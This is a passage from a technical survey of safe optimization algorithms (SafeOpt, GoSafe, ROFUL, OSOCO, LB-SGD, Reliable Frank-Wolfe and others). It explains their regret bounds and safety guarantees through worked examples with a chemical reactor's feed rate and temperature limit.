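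Researchers disagree about which constant an engineer is more likely to know. Bottero and colleagues call the Lipschitz constant a difficult tuning parameter, and Berkenkamp and colleagues find a kernel more intuitive to specify. Fiedler and colleagues doubt that engineers can derive the norm bound. Their algorithm, LoSBO, instead relies on a known upper limit for the Lipschitz constant, according to Stenger and colleagues. An engineer who knows how fast a temperature can respond to feed may prefer LoSBO, but every method in this family needs some constant of this kind.

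### A larger seed set in return for low regret

The theorems for SafeOpt and StageOpt concern the operator's final setting and do not limit the output lost while searching for it. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) addresses that loss with an algorithm, SGP-UCB, that first takes readings to estimate which settings are safe and then applies the GP-UCB rule to those it has certified. The paper proves that regret, measured against the best safe setting overall rather than the best reachable one, grows more slowly than T.

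SGP-UCB doesn't need a known Lipschitz constant, but it makes a stronger assumption about the seed set. SafeOpt can start from a single safe setting, whereas SGP-UCB needs a seed set with enough information about the constraint to certify the best setting, even if unsafe settings lie between the seed set and that setting. An operator with years of records at many feed rates may have such a seed set, but a clinician with a new patient probably does not.

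### Crossing an unsafe gap

*GoSafe* (2021) offers another way to reach safe settings that are not connected to the seed set. It applies to systems such as robots, where the operator can watch the system's state during a trial and step in. The algorithm first explores around the seed set much as SafeOpt does, and records the states from which a certified controller is known to keep the system safe.

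When the certified set stops growing, GoSafe tries a setting outside it. If the system reaches the edge of the recorded states, GoSafe stops the trial and switches to a certified controller that can take over from there. If the trial finishes without a switch, the new setting is safe and joins the certified set, and local exploration restarts around it. A setting that led to a switch may be worth retrying once the recorded states cover a larger region.

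With probability at least 1 − δ, GoSafe comes within ε of the best setting in its own reachable set, which can include separate safe regions, so it finds the global optimum to within ε if that set contains it. In the reactor with an unsafe band between feed rates of 12 and 13, the operator could start a run at 14 and drop back to 10 if the temperature left the range from which a rate of 10 is known to be safe. SafeOpt could not make this run, because it has to certify a setting before trying it. GoSafe only has to keep the temperature below the limit during the run, so it can test a setting that would be unsafe without intervention. This depends on the operator stepping in fast enough, so it would not work for a reaction that runs away within seconds.

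## Proofs for linear and changing limits

If the reactor has to earn money while the operator learns, the result of every round matters, so the operator needs a limit on regret. SafeOpt's theorem does not give one. The best-developed proofs of such limits are for linear constraints, g(x) = ⟨a, x⟩ − b, where a is a list of d unknown weights and b is a known positive number.

In these proofs, x is usually the change from a setting already known to be safe, so x = 0 means leaving the reactor as it is. At that setting g(0) = −b, so b is the margin at the start. Each weight is the rise in peak temperature per unit increase in one control, such as feed rate or coolant temperature.

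With a linear constraint, the safe settings form one connected region. If a change is safe, so is every smaller change in the same direction. The proofs can therefore compare the operator with the best safe setting overall, not just the best reachable one.

### From readings to the two sets

Let zₛ be the noisy reading of ⟨a, xₛ⟩ in round s. The regularised least-squares estimate of a before round t is

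âₜ = Vₜ⁻¹ Σ xₛzₛ, with Vₜ = λI + Σ xₛxₛᵀ,

where both sums run over the earlier rounds and λ is a small positive constant that keeps the estimate stable. The matrix Vₜ records how much the trials so far have explored each direction. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights lie in every round inside the ellipsoid of all v that satisfy

(v − âₜ)ᵀ Vₜ (v − âₜ) ≤ βₜ², where βₜ = R √(d ln((1 + (t − 1)L²/λ)/δ)) + √λ·S.

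R describes the size of the noise, and L and S are upper bounds on the lengths of x and a, respectively. For v in this ellipsoid, ⟨v, x⟩ ranges from ⟨âₜ, x⟩ − wₜ(x) to ⟨âₜ, x⟩ + wₜ(x), where wₜ(x) = βₜ√(xᵀVₜ⁻¹x). The certified set contains every x with ⟨âₜ, x⟩ + wₜ(x) ≤ b, and the optimistic set contains every x with ⟨âₜ, x⟩ − wₜ(x) ≤ b.

For example, suppose βₜ = 3, b = 2 and both estimated weights are 1. The operator has varied the first control often and the second rarely, so Vₜ is diagonal with entries 100 and 4. For a one-unit change, w is 0.3 in the first control and 1.5 in the second. The operator can certify an increase of up to 2/1.3 ≈ 1.54 in the first control, but only 2/2.5 = 0.8 in the second. The optimistic set has no upper bound in the second control, because a weight of −0.5 is still consistent with the data.

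The cap S also gives a seed set. Since ⟨a, x⟩ is at most S times the length of x, every change of length b/S or less is known to be safe before any data arrive.

### Exploring first

*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) proves a regret bound for a loss that is also linear, ⟨μ, x⟩ with μ unknown. The limit, ⟨μ, Bx⟩ ≤ c, depends on the same μ, and the operator knows B and c. The operator never measures ⟨μ, Bx⟩ and learns about it only through the loss.

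Their algorithm, Safe-LUCB, spends the first T′ rounds trying random settings from the seed set. In each later round, it plays the certified setting with the lowest plausible loss. The proof splits the regret of each later round into two parts. The first is the error in estimating the loss, which adds up to about √T, as it does without safety constraints. The second, which Amani and colleagues call the regret of safety, is never positive in an ordinary bandit problem, because the best setting is always among the candidates and the optimistic choice looks at least as good. It can be positive here because the best safe setting may not yet be certified, so the algorithm may have to play a worse one.

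The length of the exploration depends on Δ, the margin at the best safe setting. After T′ random trials, the uncertainty at any setting is of order β/√T′. Once this uncertainty falls well below Δ, the best setting enters the certified set and the regret of safety disappears. The number of exploration rounds needed is therefore proportional to β²/Δ², with the same inverse-square dependence on the margin as in the earlier calculation for repeated readings. If the operator knows Δ, or a positive lower bound on it, total regret is of order √T up to logarithms.

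If Δ = 0, no finite amount of exploration certifies the best setting, and the proof gives only T^(2/3). This is the more interesting case, because with a linear loss and a convex range of settings, Δ is positive only if the best setting would be the same without the safety limit, for example because the feed pump reaches its maximum first. The guarantee is also T^(2/3) if the operator does not know Δ. Amani and colleagues propose a variant that estimates a lower bound on Δ during exploration and stops exploring once it has done enough. In their simulation it improves on the cautious version, but they do not prove a better rate for it. They also leave open whether any algorithm could beat T^(2/3) when Δ = 0.

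*Safe Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Safety Constraints* (Chaudhary and Kalathil, 2021) achieves the same rate in a harder problem, where the loss may change arbitrarily from round to round as long as it stays convex. For example, market prices might change daily, and the operator might learn each day's prices only after choosing the feed rate. Regret then compares the operator's loss with that of the best fixed safe setting in hindsight. A known margin at the optimum does not help, because the optimum depends on prices that nobody can foresee.

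Their algorithm, SO-PGD, explores for T₀ rounds with small random changes around a known safe setting. It then computes a certified set once and runs projected gradient descent inside it: each round it takes a step that would have lowered the latest loss and, if the step leaves the certified set, moves to the nearest point inside. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret has three parts:

- T₀, because each exploration round may lose a fixed amount;
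- √T, the usual regret of gradient descent;
- T/√T₀, because the certified set stops short of the true limit by about 1/√T₀, and this loss recurs in every remaining round.

For a million rounds, the first and third parts compare as follows.

| Exploration rounds | Lost while exploring | Lost to the gap afterwards | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 31,600 | 32,600 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
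| 100,000 | 100,000 | 3,200 | 103,200 |

The two parts balance at T₀ = T^(2/3), and no other choice improves the order. In Chaudhary and Kalathil's simulation of one million rounds, regret divided by t^(2/3) levelled off at about 20 for linear losses and about 4 for quadratic ones, so the rate is not just the result of a loose proof. SO-PGD wastes information by never using the constraint readings from the 990,000 rounds after exploration. Chaudhary and Kalathil left open whether √T regret was possible without further assumptions.

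### Choosing optimistically, then shrinking

An obvious remedy, updating the certified set in every round and always playing its most promising member, can get stuck on a worse choice. Suppose the operator can change either of two controls, each earning 1 per unit of change, and the margin b is 1. The first control's weight lies between 0.9 and 1.0, so the operator can certify a change of 1.0. The second's lies between 0.4 and 1.25, so the operator can certify only 0.8. If the second control's true weight is 0.8, its true limit is 1.25 and it is the better choice. An operator who picks the best certified change will always use the first control and never learn that the second is better.

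The solution is to choose from the optimistic set and then scale the choice down until it is safe. In the example, the optimistic limits are 1.11 for the first control and 2.5 for the second. The operator picks 2.5 for the second control and scales it down to 0.8. The reward this round is 0.2 lower than from the safe choice of the first control, but the operator gets a reading on the second control, which is the one that matters.

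*Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) introduced this step in an algorithm called ROFUL, which treats the problem as one of choosing a direction. If the reward is linear and the best safe setting has a higher reward than x = 0, that setting must lie as far out in its direction as safety and the range of settings allow. ROFUL uses the optimistic set to choose the direction, then uses the certified set to choose how far to go.

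An example with one control is enough to show how the loss shrinks. Suppose a higher setting of the control is always better. Let b = 1 and let the true slope be 0.8, so the true limit is 1.25.

| Slope known to lie in | Optimistic pick | Scale factor | Setting tried | Shortfall from 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 1.0 | 1.67 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 to 0.85 | 1.33 | 0.88 | 1.18 | 0.07 |

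The optimistic pick is 1 divided by the lowest plausible slope, and it would have been unsafe both times. The setting tried is 1 divided by the highest plausible slope, which is safe. As the range of plausible slopes narrows, both settings approach 1.25.

In any number of dimensions, the loss from shrinking has a simple limit. Let x̃ be the optimistic pick, γ the largest scale factor that makes it safe with certainty under the bounds, and x = γx̃ the setting tried. If γ is below 1, then γ(⟨â, x̃⟩ + w(x̃)) = b. Since x̃ is in the optimistic set, ⟨â, x̃⟩ is at most b + w(x̃). Combining the two gives

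1 − γ ≤ 2w(x)/b.

The share the operator gives up is therefore at most twice the uncertainty at the setting tried, divided by the starting margin. In the first row of the table, the uncertainty at x = 1 is ±0.2, and the operator gives up 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 of the optimistic pick.

This is why the method needs no separate exploration phase. Whenever shrinking costs a lot, the constraint is very uncertain at the setting tried, so the reading there is valuable. A trial in an uncertain direction enlarges Vₜ in that direction and reduces w for later trials. For changes of length at most 1 and λ at least 1, the sum of wₜ(xₜ) over the run is at most

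β_T √(2dT ln(1 + T/(λd))).

Since β_T grows roughly as √d, total regret is of order (d/b)√T up to logarithms. With one control, the slope's uncertainty after t rounds is about 1/√t, which sums to about 2,000 over a million rounds, compared with 20,000 in the best row of the SO-PGD table.

The argument requires each trial to measure the quantity that is limited. In Amani and colleagues' problem, a trial at x measures ⟨μ, x⟩, but the limit applies to ⟨μ, Bx⟩. The operator could then keep shrinking x in some direction without learning the limit there, so the √T proof does not carry over directly.

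An algorithm can also reach √T regret without shrinking. Pacchiano and colleagues search only the certified set, but widen the confidence bounds on the reward by a fixed factor, which makes poorly known directions look more attractive. According to Hutchinson and colleagues, this approach also gives d√T regret when adapted to constraints that must hold in every round. They expect ROFUL, which avoids the fixed factor, to do better when the constraint is less restrictive.

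ROFUL also has a sharper proven guarantee for problems in which one direction is clearly best. If every safe setting in any other direction earns less than the best setting by at least a fixed gap, ROFUL chooses a wrong direction only about d² ln²T times, multiplied by a constant that depends on the gap and on b. If the operator knows the gap, a modified version can identify the best direction and then treat the problem as having one control. Its regret is of order d²/gap + √T, so the number of controls no longer multiplies √T.

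However, the constants in these limits are large. In an example with two controls, b = 1, noise of size 1 and δ = 0.01, suppose the weights of reward and constraint and the changes all have length at most 1. ROFUL's theorem then limits regret to about 208,000 over a million rounds and about 14,900 over 10,000 rounds. An operator who never moved from x = 0 would lose at most 10,000 over the shorter run. The formula is useful for comparing how methods scale, but it gives no guarantee about production for short runs.

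### Shrinking when costs change

Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh (2024) use the same step in *Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints* to answer the question that Chaudhary and Kalathil left open. They keep the assumptions of SO-PGD, including arbitrarily changing convex losses, and prove regret of order d√T with no violations. Their algorithm, OSOCO, passes the optimistic set to an ordinary online learning method, which proposes a setting. OSOCO then shrinks the proposal into the certified set, and the operator tries the result.

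They shrink the proposal because moving it to the nearest certified setting could change its direction. The operator would then get a reading about a different direction, and the proposed one might remain uncertain.

When the losses change, the learning method needs a stable set of options, but the optimistic set changes with every reading. OSOCO therefore works in phases and updates both sets only when the determinant of V has doubled. For a fixed β, doubling the determinant shrinks the ellipsoid's volume by a factor of about 1.4. The learning method restarts in each phase, but there are at most 2d ln T phases, or 55 for two controls and a million rounds, so the restarts have little effect on performance.

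The proof splits the regret into two parts. The first is the extra loss from playing the shrunken setting, which the inequality above bounds. The second is the optimistic regret, which the operator would have if the unsafe proposals could be played. The optimistic set contains every safe setting, so the learning method can always choose the best fixed safe setting.

The optimistic choice is hard to compute because the optimistic set is usually not convex. A setting belongs to this set if it satisfies the linear inequality for at least one plausible weight vector, whereas the certified set is convex because its settings must satisfy the inequality for every plausible vector. Hutchinson and colleagues give a faster version of OSOCO that enlarges the optimistic set slightly and divides it into 2d convex pieces. It runs gradient descent in each piece and learns which piece to use. Its regret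 is of order d^(3/2)√T, which for nine controls is three times that of the original version.

*Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) reduces the computation further for problems with a fixed linear reward. Thompson sampling adds random noise to the current estimates, in proportion to their uncertainty, and then acts as if the result were correct. The paper's algorithm, S-COLTS, adds one random vector to the estimated reward weights and subtracts the same vector from the weights of every constraint. With a constant probability, this makes the truly best setting both feasible and attractive in the perturbed problem. If each constraint had separate noise, this would happen less often as constraints were added, and the bounds in known proofs for such noise grow exponentially with the number of constraints.

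S-COLTS solves the perturbed problem, which has only linear constraints besides the known range of settings, and shrinks the solution towards a known safe setting. With high probability it never violates a constraint, and its regret is of order d^(3/2)√T multiplied by

1 + (reward gap of the safe setting)/(margin of the safe setting).

Suppose all quantities are scaled to be at most 1, and the safe setting earns 0.2 less than the best one. The factor is then 3 with a margin of 0.1 and 21 with a margin of 0.01. An operator who knows several safe settings should therefore start from the one with the smallest ratio of shortfall to margin, even if another earns more.

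### Sridharan and Yoo's general algorithm

The shrinking step is one case of a wider scheme. Sridharan and Yoo allow any set of settings, bounded losses that change arbitrarily, and constraints from any specified class of functions F. After each round, the operator sees the whole loss function but only a noisy signal about the constraint. Conditions outside the operator's control may also change from round to round.

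The algorithm combines three components.

1. A regression oracle is any method that predicts the constraint values at the settings tried, with a known limit Q on its total squared error. The algorithm keeps every function in F whose squared distance from these predictions is at most Q. With high probability the true constraint is among them. A setting belongs to the optimistic set if at least one remaining function allows it, and to the certified set if they all do.
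2. A learning oracle is any method with low regret when safety plays no part. It proposes a probability distribution over the optimistic set.
3. A mapping turns that proposal into a distribution over the certified set, from which the algorithm draws the setting to try.

The quality of the mapping depends on κ, the extra loss from playing the mapped setting instead of the proposal, divided by the remaining disagreement about the constraint at the mapped setting. This disagreement is the difference between the highest and lowest values that the remaining functions give there. A small κ means that the operator never takes a large extra loss without learning something about the constraint. In the one-control example, the first row loses 1.67 − 1.00 = 0.67, and the disagreement at x = 1 is 0.4, so the ratio is 1.67. In the second row the ratio is 1.33.

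With high probability every setting tried is safe, and regret is at most

κ · min over α of {αT + 20·Q·E(α)/α} + (regret of the learning oracle) + a term of order √T.

E(α) is the eluder dimension of F, the length of the longest sequence of settings at each of which two functions in F could still differ by more than about α despite agreeing closely at all the earlier settings. The expression in braces bounds the sum of these differences over the run. Differences smaller than α add at most αT to the sum, and larger ones can occur only a limited number of times.

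For linear constraints, Q is of order d ln T and E(α) of order d ln(1/α). The best α is then about d ln T/√T, and the braces come to about d√T ln T. Shrinking serves as the mapping, and its κ is at most the largest length of x divided by b, times the Lipschitz constant of the loss. With linear losses too, Sridharan and Yoo obtain regret of order

(d/b) √T ln(T/(dδ)).

Halving the starting margin doubles this limit. The proof assumes that every setting within distance b of the origin is safe. A seed containing only x = 0 would not be enough, because a reading there gives no information about the weights.

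For m linear constraints, each measured separately, the general scheme's regret bound grows by a factor of m. The bound in OSOCO's theorem grows only logarithmically with the number of constraints, so it is stronger for a reactor with many limits. But the general scheme also covers constraints that apply a known increasing function to a linear one. Regret then depends on how much the slope of the increasing function varies, since different weights are hard to distinguish where it is flat.

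Sridharan and Yoo need a different mapping for a finite list of settings. They assume in this case that any two candidate constraint functions differ by at least a fixed amount somewhere in the seed set. The mapping plays the most informative certified setting until only one candidate function remains, and then follows the learning oracle. The general framework therefore also includes explore-first methods, provided that the seed set is rich enough to identify the constraint.

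Outside such cases, the theorem mainly reduces one problem to another, and applying it still requires finding a mapping with a small κ. The best mapping for a given κ is the solution to a minimax problem, which may be too hard to compute. The general proof that a suitable learning oracle exists does not construct one. Sridharan and Yoo also show that for some problems no adequate mapping exists, in which case no method that stays safe can make its average regret vanish.

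### Curved limits and several readings per round

Exploring near the seed works for a linear constraint because the weights are the same everywhere. If the constraint curves, readings near the seed don't determine it further out. *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Multi-Point Feedback* (Hutchinson and Alizadeh, 2024) handles curvature by assuming that the second derivative of g in any direction lies between two known positive numbers, M and L.

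In each round the operator tries d + 1 settings: a central one, xₜ, and one slightly displaced along each control. The differences between their readings give an estimate of the gradient. Apart from a small correction for the error in this estimate, g at any other setting x lies between

g(xₜ) + ⟨∇g(xₜ), x − xₜ⟩ + (M/2)‖x − xₜ‖² and g(xₜ) + ⟨∇g(xₜ), x − xₜ⟩ + (L/2)‖x − xₜ‖².

The lower expression defines the optimistic set and the upper one defines the certified set. Suppose the true constraint is g(x) = x² − 1, so the true limit is x = 1. The second derivative is 2, but the operator knows only that it lies between 1 and 4. At x = 0, g is −1 and the slope is zero, so the operator can certify settings up to 0.71, while the optimistic set extends to 1.41. Recomputing the bounds at 0.71 extends the certified set to 0.97 and shrinks the optimistic set to 1.02. After one more round, the operator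 can certify settings up to 0.999.

The algorithm takes a gradient step within the optimistic set, moves the central setting as far towards the result as the certified set allows, and then pulls it back slightly so that the displaced trials are safe too. With d + 1 readings per round, regret is of order d√T and no violations occur. The regret bound also grows with the ratio L/M, because a wider range of possible curvatures leaves a wider gap between the two sets.

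This result requires exact readings. The proof sets the displacement to roughly 1/T, and the algorithm divides any reading error by the displacement when it computes the gradient. In a run of 10,000 rounds with a displacement of 0.0001, a thermometer error of 0.01 degrees could change the estimated slope by 100 degrees per unit. The method suits a deterministic simulator or a very precise instrument better than an ordinary reactor.

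### Limits that drift

All these certificates are permanent because the constraint is assumed never to change, but real limits often change. Suppose fouling of the cooling jacket can raise the reactor's peak temperature by up to 0.1 degrees per day at any given feed rate. A setting with a certified margin of 1 degree today is then certain to be safe for only ten more days unless the operator takes another reading.

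*Safety in the Face of Adversity* (Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy, 2025) proves that zero violation is possible if the constraint function gₜ changes by at most a known amount ν per round at every setting x. Its simplest algorithm chooses the setting that minimises the previous round's loss subject to gₜ₋₁(x) + ν ≤ 0. This setting is safe in the current round because gₜ(x) can exceed gₜ₋₁(x) by at most ν.

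Regret here compares the operator with the best safe setting of each separate round, because a single fixed setting may not stay safe throughout. Let V_f be the total drift of the loss, the sum over rounds of its largest change at any setting, and let V_g = νT be the corresponding limit on the drift of the constraint. For losses with curvature bounded away from zero, regret is of order

√((V_f + V_g)T).

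If the total drift stays the same however long the run, the bound on total regret grows as √T. But if the jacket keeps fouling at a constant rate ν, the term V_gT equals νT², and the bound on average regret never falls below about √ν. With ν = 0.01 and the other constants equal to 1, that is about 0.1 per round. The operator stays safe, but the proof no longer shows that performance approaches the best possible.

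Solving a full constrained problem every day may be slow, so Hamoud and colleagues also analyse an algorithm that needs less computation. It minimises the loss plus a weight times g. If the last setting had a margin below ν, the weight must rise by a large enough step to restore the margin immediately. If the margin was larger, the weight may fall, but only by a small step, so that the next setting doesn't cross the limit. No single step size suits both cases, so the algorithm uses two. It achieves the same order of regret for these curved losses. For losses that are merely convex, the regret bound weakens to (V_f + V_g)^(1/3) T^(2/3) for the algorithm that solves the full problem and (V_f + V_g)^(1/7) T^(6/7) for the one that needs less computation.

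*Dynamic Regret Analysis of Safe Distributed Online Optimization* (2023) keeps the linear constraints fixed but lets the losses change, so the best setting can move. It extends SO-PGD to several cooperating agents that each estimate the constraints. For convex losses, its regret is of order T^(2/3)√(ln T) + T^(1/3)C, where C is the total distance that the best setting travels. This regret comes from the initial exploration, which happens once, and from following the best setting as it moves.

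Hamoud and colleagues assume that the operator sees the entire constraint function after each round, not just one noisy temperature reading. Hutchinson and colleagues allow a single reading when the limit varies at random around a fixed average. Their extension of OSOCO keeps expected regret at order √T, but guarantees only that the expected value of g is at most zero in each round, so the reactor may still overheat in some rounds. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (2026) combines noisy readings with constraints that an adversary may change every round, and limits violations but does not rule them out.

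## Proofs for gradient methods

SafeOpt and its relatives map the certified set, which takes more readings and computation as the number of parameters grows. If each parameter can take ten values, two parameters give 100 settings and ten parameters give ten billion. Using a kernel reduces the number of readings needed, but Usmanova, As and colleagues (2024), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that for the most common kernels this number may still grow exponentially with the number of parameters, d. Computation also grows, because the work of updating a Gaussian process rises with the cube of the number of readings, and choosing each trial means solving a hard optimisation problem. Usmanova and Levy (2025), in *Safe Primal-Dual Optimization with a Single Smooth Constraint*, put the practical limit at about 15 parameters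 and 200 readings.

In a gradient method, the operator starts at one safe setting, estimates which direction improves performance and how fast the margin shrinks in that direction, and takes a step short enough to be safe. The operator then repeats this at the new setting, without using the map. A gradient has only d numbers, so the work per step grows modestly with d.

### The log barrier

Papers on these methods minimise, so in this section f is a cost, such as the negative of the reactor's output. LB-SGD, the algorithm of Usmanova and colleagues, replaces the problem and its m constraints with a single function to minimise:

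B(x) = f(x) − η Σᵢ log(−gᵢ(x)), summed over i = 1, …, m.

As a setting approaches a limit, its margin −gᵢ(x) goes to zero and B(x) goes to infinity. The gradient of B is

∇B(x) = ∇f(x) + η Σᵢ ∇gᵢ(x)/(−gᵢ(x)).

The first term pulls towards lower cost. The second pushes away from each limit with a strength set by the positive number η, and the push doubles whenever the margin to that limit halves.

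Suppose each extra tonne of hourly feed lowers the cost by 1 and raises the peak temperature by 2 degrees, and η = 0.1. The gradients of the cost and the barrier cancel when 0.1 × 2/margin = 1, which gives a margin of 0.2 degrees. The reactor then runs 0.1 tonnes per hour below the highest safe feed rate. In general, when f and the constraints are convex, the minimiser of B has a cost at most mη above that of the best safe setting. A smaller η therefore gives a final setting with a lower cost but closer to the limit.

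### Estimating the gradient

The operator has no formula for f or g and must estimate both gradients from readings. LB-SGD averages n readings at the current setting x to estimate each margin. It also picks n random directions s₁, …, sₙ of length 1, takes a reading a short distance ν away in each, and computes

(d/n) Σⱼ sⱼ · [y(x + νsⱼ) − y(x)]/ν,

where y is the reading of f or of a constraint. Each term measures the slope along one random direction. The factor d is there because a random direction captures, on average, only a 1/d share of the gradient.

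A small ν magnifies the noise, as it does with the displaced trials for curved limits. If ν is large, curvature distorts the estimate and the nearby trial may be unsafe. LB-SGD therefore reduces ν as the margin shrinks. It also gives every random direction the same length, because normally distributed displacements would occasionally land far outside the safe region.

### A step that cannot cross the limit

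The safety proof needs a smoothness constant M, the largest rate at which the slope of g can change per unit of distance. Let α be the margin and θ the size of g's slope along the step. A step of length r then raises g by at most θr + Mr²/2. LB-SGD keeps

r ≤ α/(2θ + √(αM)).

Write D for the denominator. At the longest step allowed, the rise in g is at most

αθ/D + α²M/(2D²) = (α/2) · (2θD + αM)/D².

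Since D² = 2θD + √(αM)·D, and D is at least √(αM), the last fraction is at most 1. The rise is therefore at most α/2, so each step leaves at least half the margin, and repeated steps never cross the limit.

With noisy readings, LB-SGD replaces α with a lower confidence bound and θ with an upper one. Both changes shorten the step. It divides δ equally among the 2m + 1 estimates in each of the T rounds, so with probability at least 1 − δ every trial in the run is safe, including the nearby ones.

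A second cap serves progress rather than safety. The barrier's slope changes quickly near a limit, and a long step could overshoot its minimum. LB-SGD therefore also keeps r below the size of the estimated barrier gradient divided by

K = M_f + 10η Σᵢ Mᵢ/αᵢ + 8η Σᵢ θᵢ²/αᵢ²,

where M_f is the smoothness constant of the cost.

One step at the reactor shows how the two caps work. Let η = 0.1 as before and M = 1, and let the cost fall by 1 per tonne, so that M_f = 0. Suppose the readings give a margin of 1.2 ± 0.2 degrees and a slope for g of 1.8 ± 0.2 degrees per tonne.

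1. The estimated barrier slope is −1 + 0.1 × 1.8/1.2 = −0.85, so the feed rate should rise.
2. The cautious values are α = 1 and θ = 2. The safety cap is 1/(4 + 1) = 0.2 tonnes.
3. K is 1 + 3.2 = 4.2, so the progress cap is 0.85/4.2 ≈ 0.202 tonnes.
4. The operator raises the feed rate by 0.2 tonnes. At worst g rises by 2 × 0.2 + 0.04/2 = 0.42 degrees, which leaves at least 0.58 degrees of margin.

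The next table repeats the calculation for other margins, with exact readings and a slope of 2 throughout.

| Margin (degrees) | Barrier slope | Safety cap (tonnes) | Progress cap (tonnes) | Change in feed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.8 | 0.200 | 0.190 | +0.190 |
| 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.106 | 0.041 | +0.041 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.045 | 0 | none |
| 0.1 | +1.0 | 0.023 | 0.003 | −0.003 |

This argument depends on M. If the true value were 40 instead of 1, the same step of 0.2 tonnes could raise g by 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 degrees and exceed a one-degree margin. *Safe Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization Using Quadratic Local Approximations* (2022), which builds a local quadratic model of each constraint instead of a barrier, suggests raising the constants after an unsafe reading, but by then the reactor has already overheated.

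*Log Barriers for Safe Non-convex Black-box Optimization* (Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour, 2019) adapted LB-SGD's forerunner from an algorithm for exact gradients. The longest step this earlier method allows is the margin divided by 2L, where L is a Lipschitz constant. If the temperature can climb by 10 degrees per tonne even at one point in the safe range, L must be at least 10, and a margin of 1 degree allows a step of at most 0.05 tonnes. LB-SGD instead uses the slope at the current setting, which is at most 2 in the example, so it allows a step four times as long.

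### How many readings it takes

A method whose steps shrink with the margin could creep up to a limit and stall there. To rule this out, Usmanova and colleagues assume that near any limit some direction leads away from all the nearby limits at once, at a rate of at least l. (For convex constraints this follows from having a starting point with a positive margin.) They prove that every margin then stays above cη, where

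c = ½ · (l/(4L(2m + 1)))ᵐ.

This number falls quickly as constraints are added. Even in the best case, l = L, it is about 0.04 for one constraint and 0.00002 for three. The bounds below absorb this factor into their constants, so they may be far too optimistic for a reactor with many limits.

Most of the readings are needed because the method divides by the margin. An error e in a margin α changes the push η/α by about ηe/α², which is about e/η when α is of order η. To know the barrier's gradient to within η, the operator must measure the margin to within about η², which takes on the order of 1/η⁴ readings. The gradients themselves only need to be accurate to within η.

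The number of steps depends on the shape of the problem. In the non-convex case, the step multiplier is at least of order η, and so is the gradient until the method stops. Each step then lowers B by at least order η³, so about 1/η³ steps are enough. The table gives the order of each count for a final accuracy ε, omitting constants and logarithms.

| Problem | Steps | Readings per step | Total with gradient readings | Total with value readings only |
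|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-convex | 1/ε³ | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε⁷ | d²/ε⁷ |
| Convex | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε⁶ | d²/ε⁶ |
| Strongly convex | 1/ε | 1/ε³ | 1/ε⁴ | d²/ε⁴ |

A function is strongly convex if its curvature never falls below a fixed positive number. Gradient readings are noisy measurements of a function's slopes, which a simulator may supply but a thermometer doesn't.

Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the value-only totals by four but squares the number of points on a grid. Improving the accuracy increases the totals more. Halving ε in the non-convex case multiplies the total by 128.

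In the two convex rows, the final setting is within ε of the best safe one. In the non-convex row, it is only nearly stationary, meaning that the gradient of the cost and the weighted gradients of the constraints almost cancel. It may be a poor local optimum, whereas SafeOpt would find the best reachable setting given enough trials. An operator with 30 parameters and a decent starting point might accept this to get a method that can run at all, but there is less reason to accept it with two or three parameters.

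### Reliable Frank-Wolfe

If the limits are linear, the operator can reuse old readings instead of starting afresh at every step. The safe region is then a polytope, a region with flat sides. *Safe Learning under Uncertain Objectives and Constraints* (Fereydounian, Shen and colleagues, 2020) estimates these sides while minimising a cost that may be non-convex. Its algorithm, Reliable Frank-Wolfe, repeats four steps.

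1. Take constraint readings at 2d points around the current setting, one on each side along every control, all at a distance r₀. Each reading gives noisy values of all the constraints.
2. Fit the weights and thresholds of all the constraints by least squares, using every reading since the start. The result is an estimated polytope.
3. Estimate the gradient of the cost, reusing earlier gradient readings to reduce noise.
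4. Find the corner of the estimated polytope that looks best according to this gradient, and move a fraction of the way towards it.

Moving only part of the way to the estimated corner protects the margin. If the step covers a fraction φ of the distance, the new margin is (1 − φ) times the old one plus φ times the margin at the corner. Suppose the old margin is 1 degree, φ is 0.1 and the estimated corner is really 0.2 degrees over the limit. The new margin is then 0.9 − 0.02 = 0.88 degrees.

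The stated counts, up to constants and logarithms, are as follows.

| Cost function | Gradient readings | Number of gradient readings | Number of constraint readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | Noisy | 1/ε² | d²/ε⁴ |
| Convex | Exact | 1/ε | d²/ε² |
| Non-convex | Noisy | 1/ε³ | d²/ε⁴ |
| Non-convex | Exact | 1/ε² | d²/ε² |

The first row is easy to check. In round t, φ is 1/(t + 2), so after t rounds at least about 1/t of the starting margin remains, apart from estimation errors. These errors shrink as one over the square root of the number of readings, so that number must grow as t² to keep them smaller than the margin. A run of 1/ε² rounds therefore needs 1/ε⁴ readings.

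The step sizes behind the other rows are too large. For a convex cost with exact gradients, φ is 2/(t + 2), which equals 1 in round 0, so the first move would go all the way to an estimated corner. With one control and symmetric noise, that corner is over the limit half the time. Using 1/(t + 2) here as well would avoid this and change the counts only by logarithmic factors. For a non-convex cost with exact gradients, φ is 1/√(t + 2). If every move heads for the same limit, 100 rounds shrink the margin to about a billionth of its starting size, far less than any realistic error in the estimated boundary. The rule for noisy gradients, 1/(t + 2)^(2/3), has the same problem over longer runs. An operator therefore could not rely on the non-convex counts without smaller steps or another safeguard.

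The guarantee also covers only the settings the algorithm moves to. The 2d trials around each setting may lie up to r₀ outside the polytope. With r₀ = 0.1 tonnes and a slope of 2 degrees per tonne, a trial could exceed the limit by 0.2 degrees, so the operator should set the limit at least that much lower.

### Avoiding division by the margin

Much of LB-SGD's inefficiency comes from dividing by a small, noisy margin. Usmanova and Levy's algorithm, SafePD, avoids this division by minimising f(x) + λg(x), where λ sets the penalty for using up the margin. The gradient of this objective is ∇f(x) + λ∇g(x), so noise has no extra effect near the limit.

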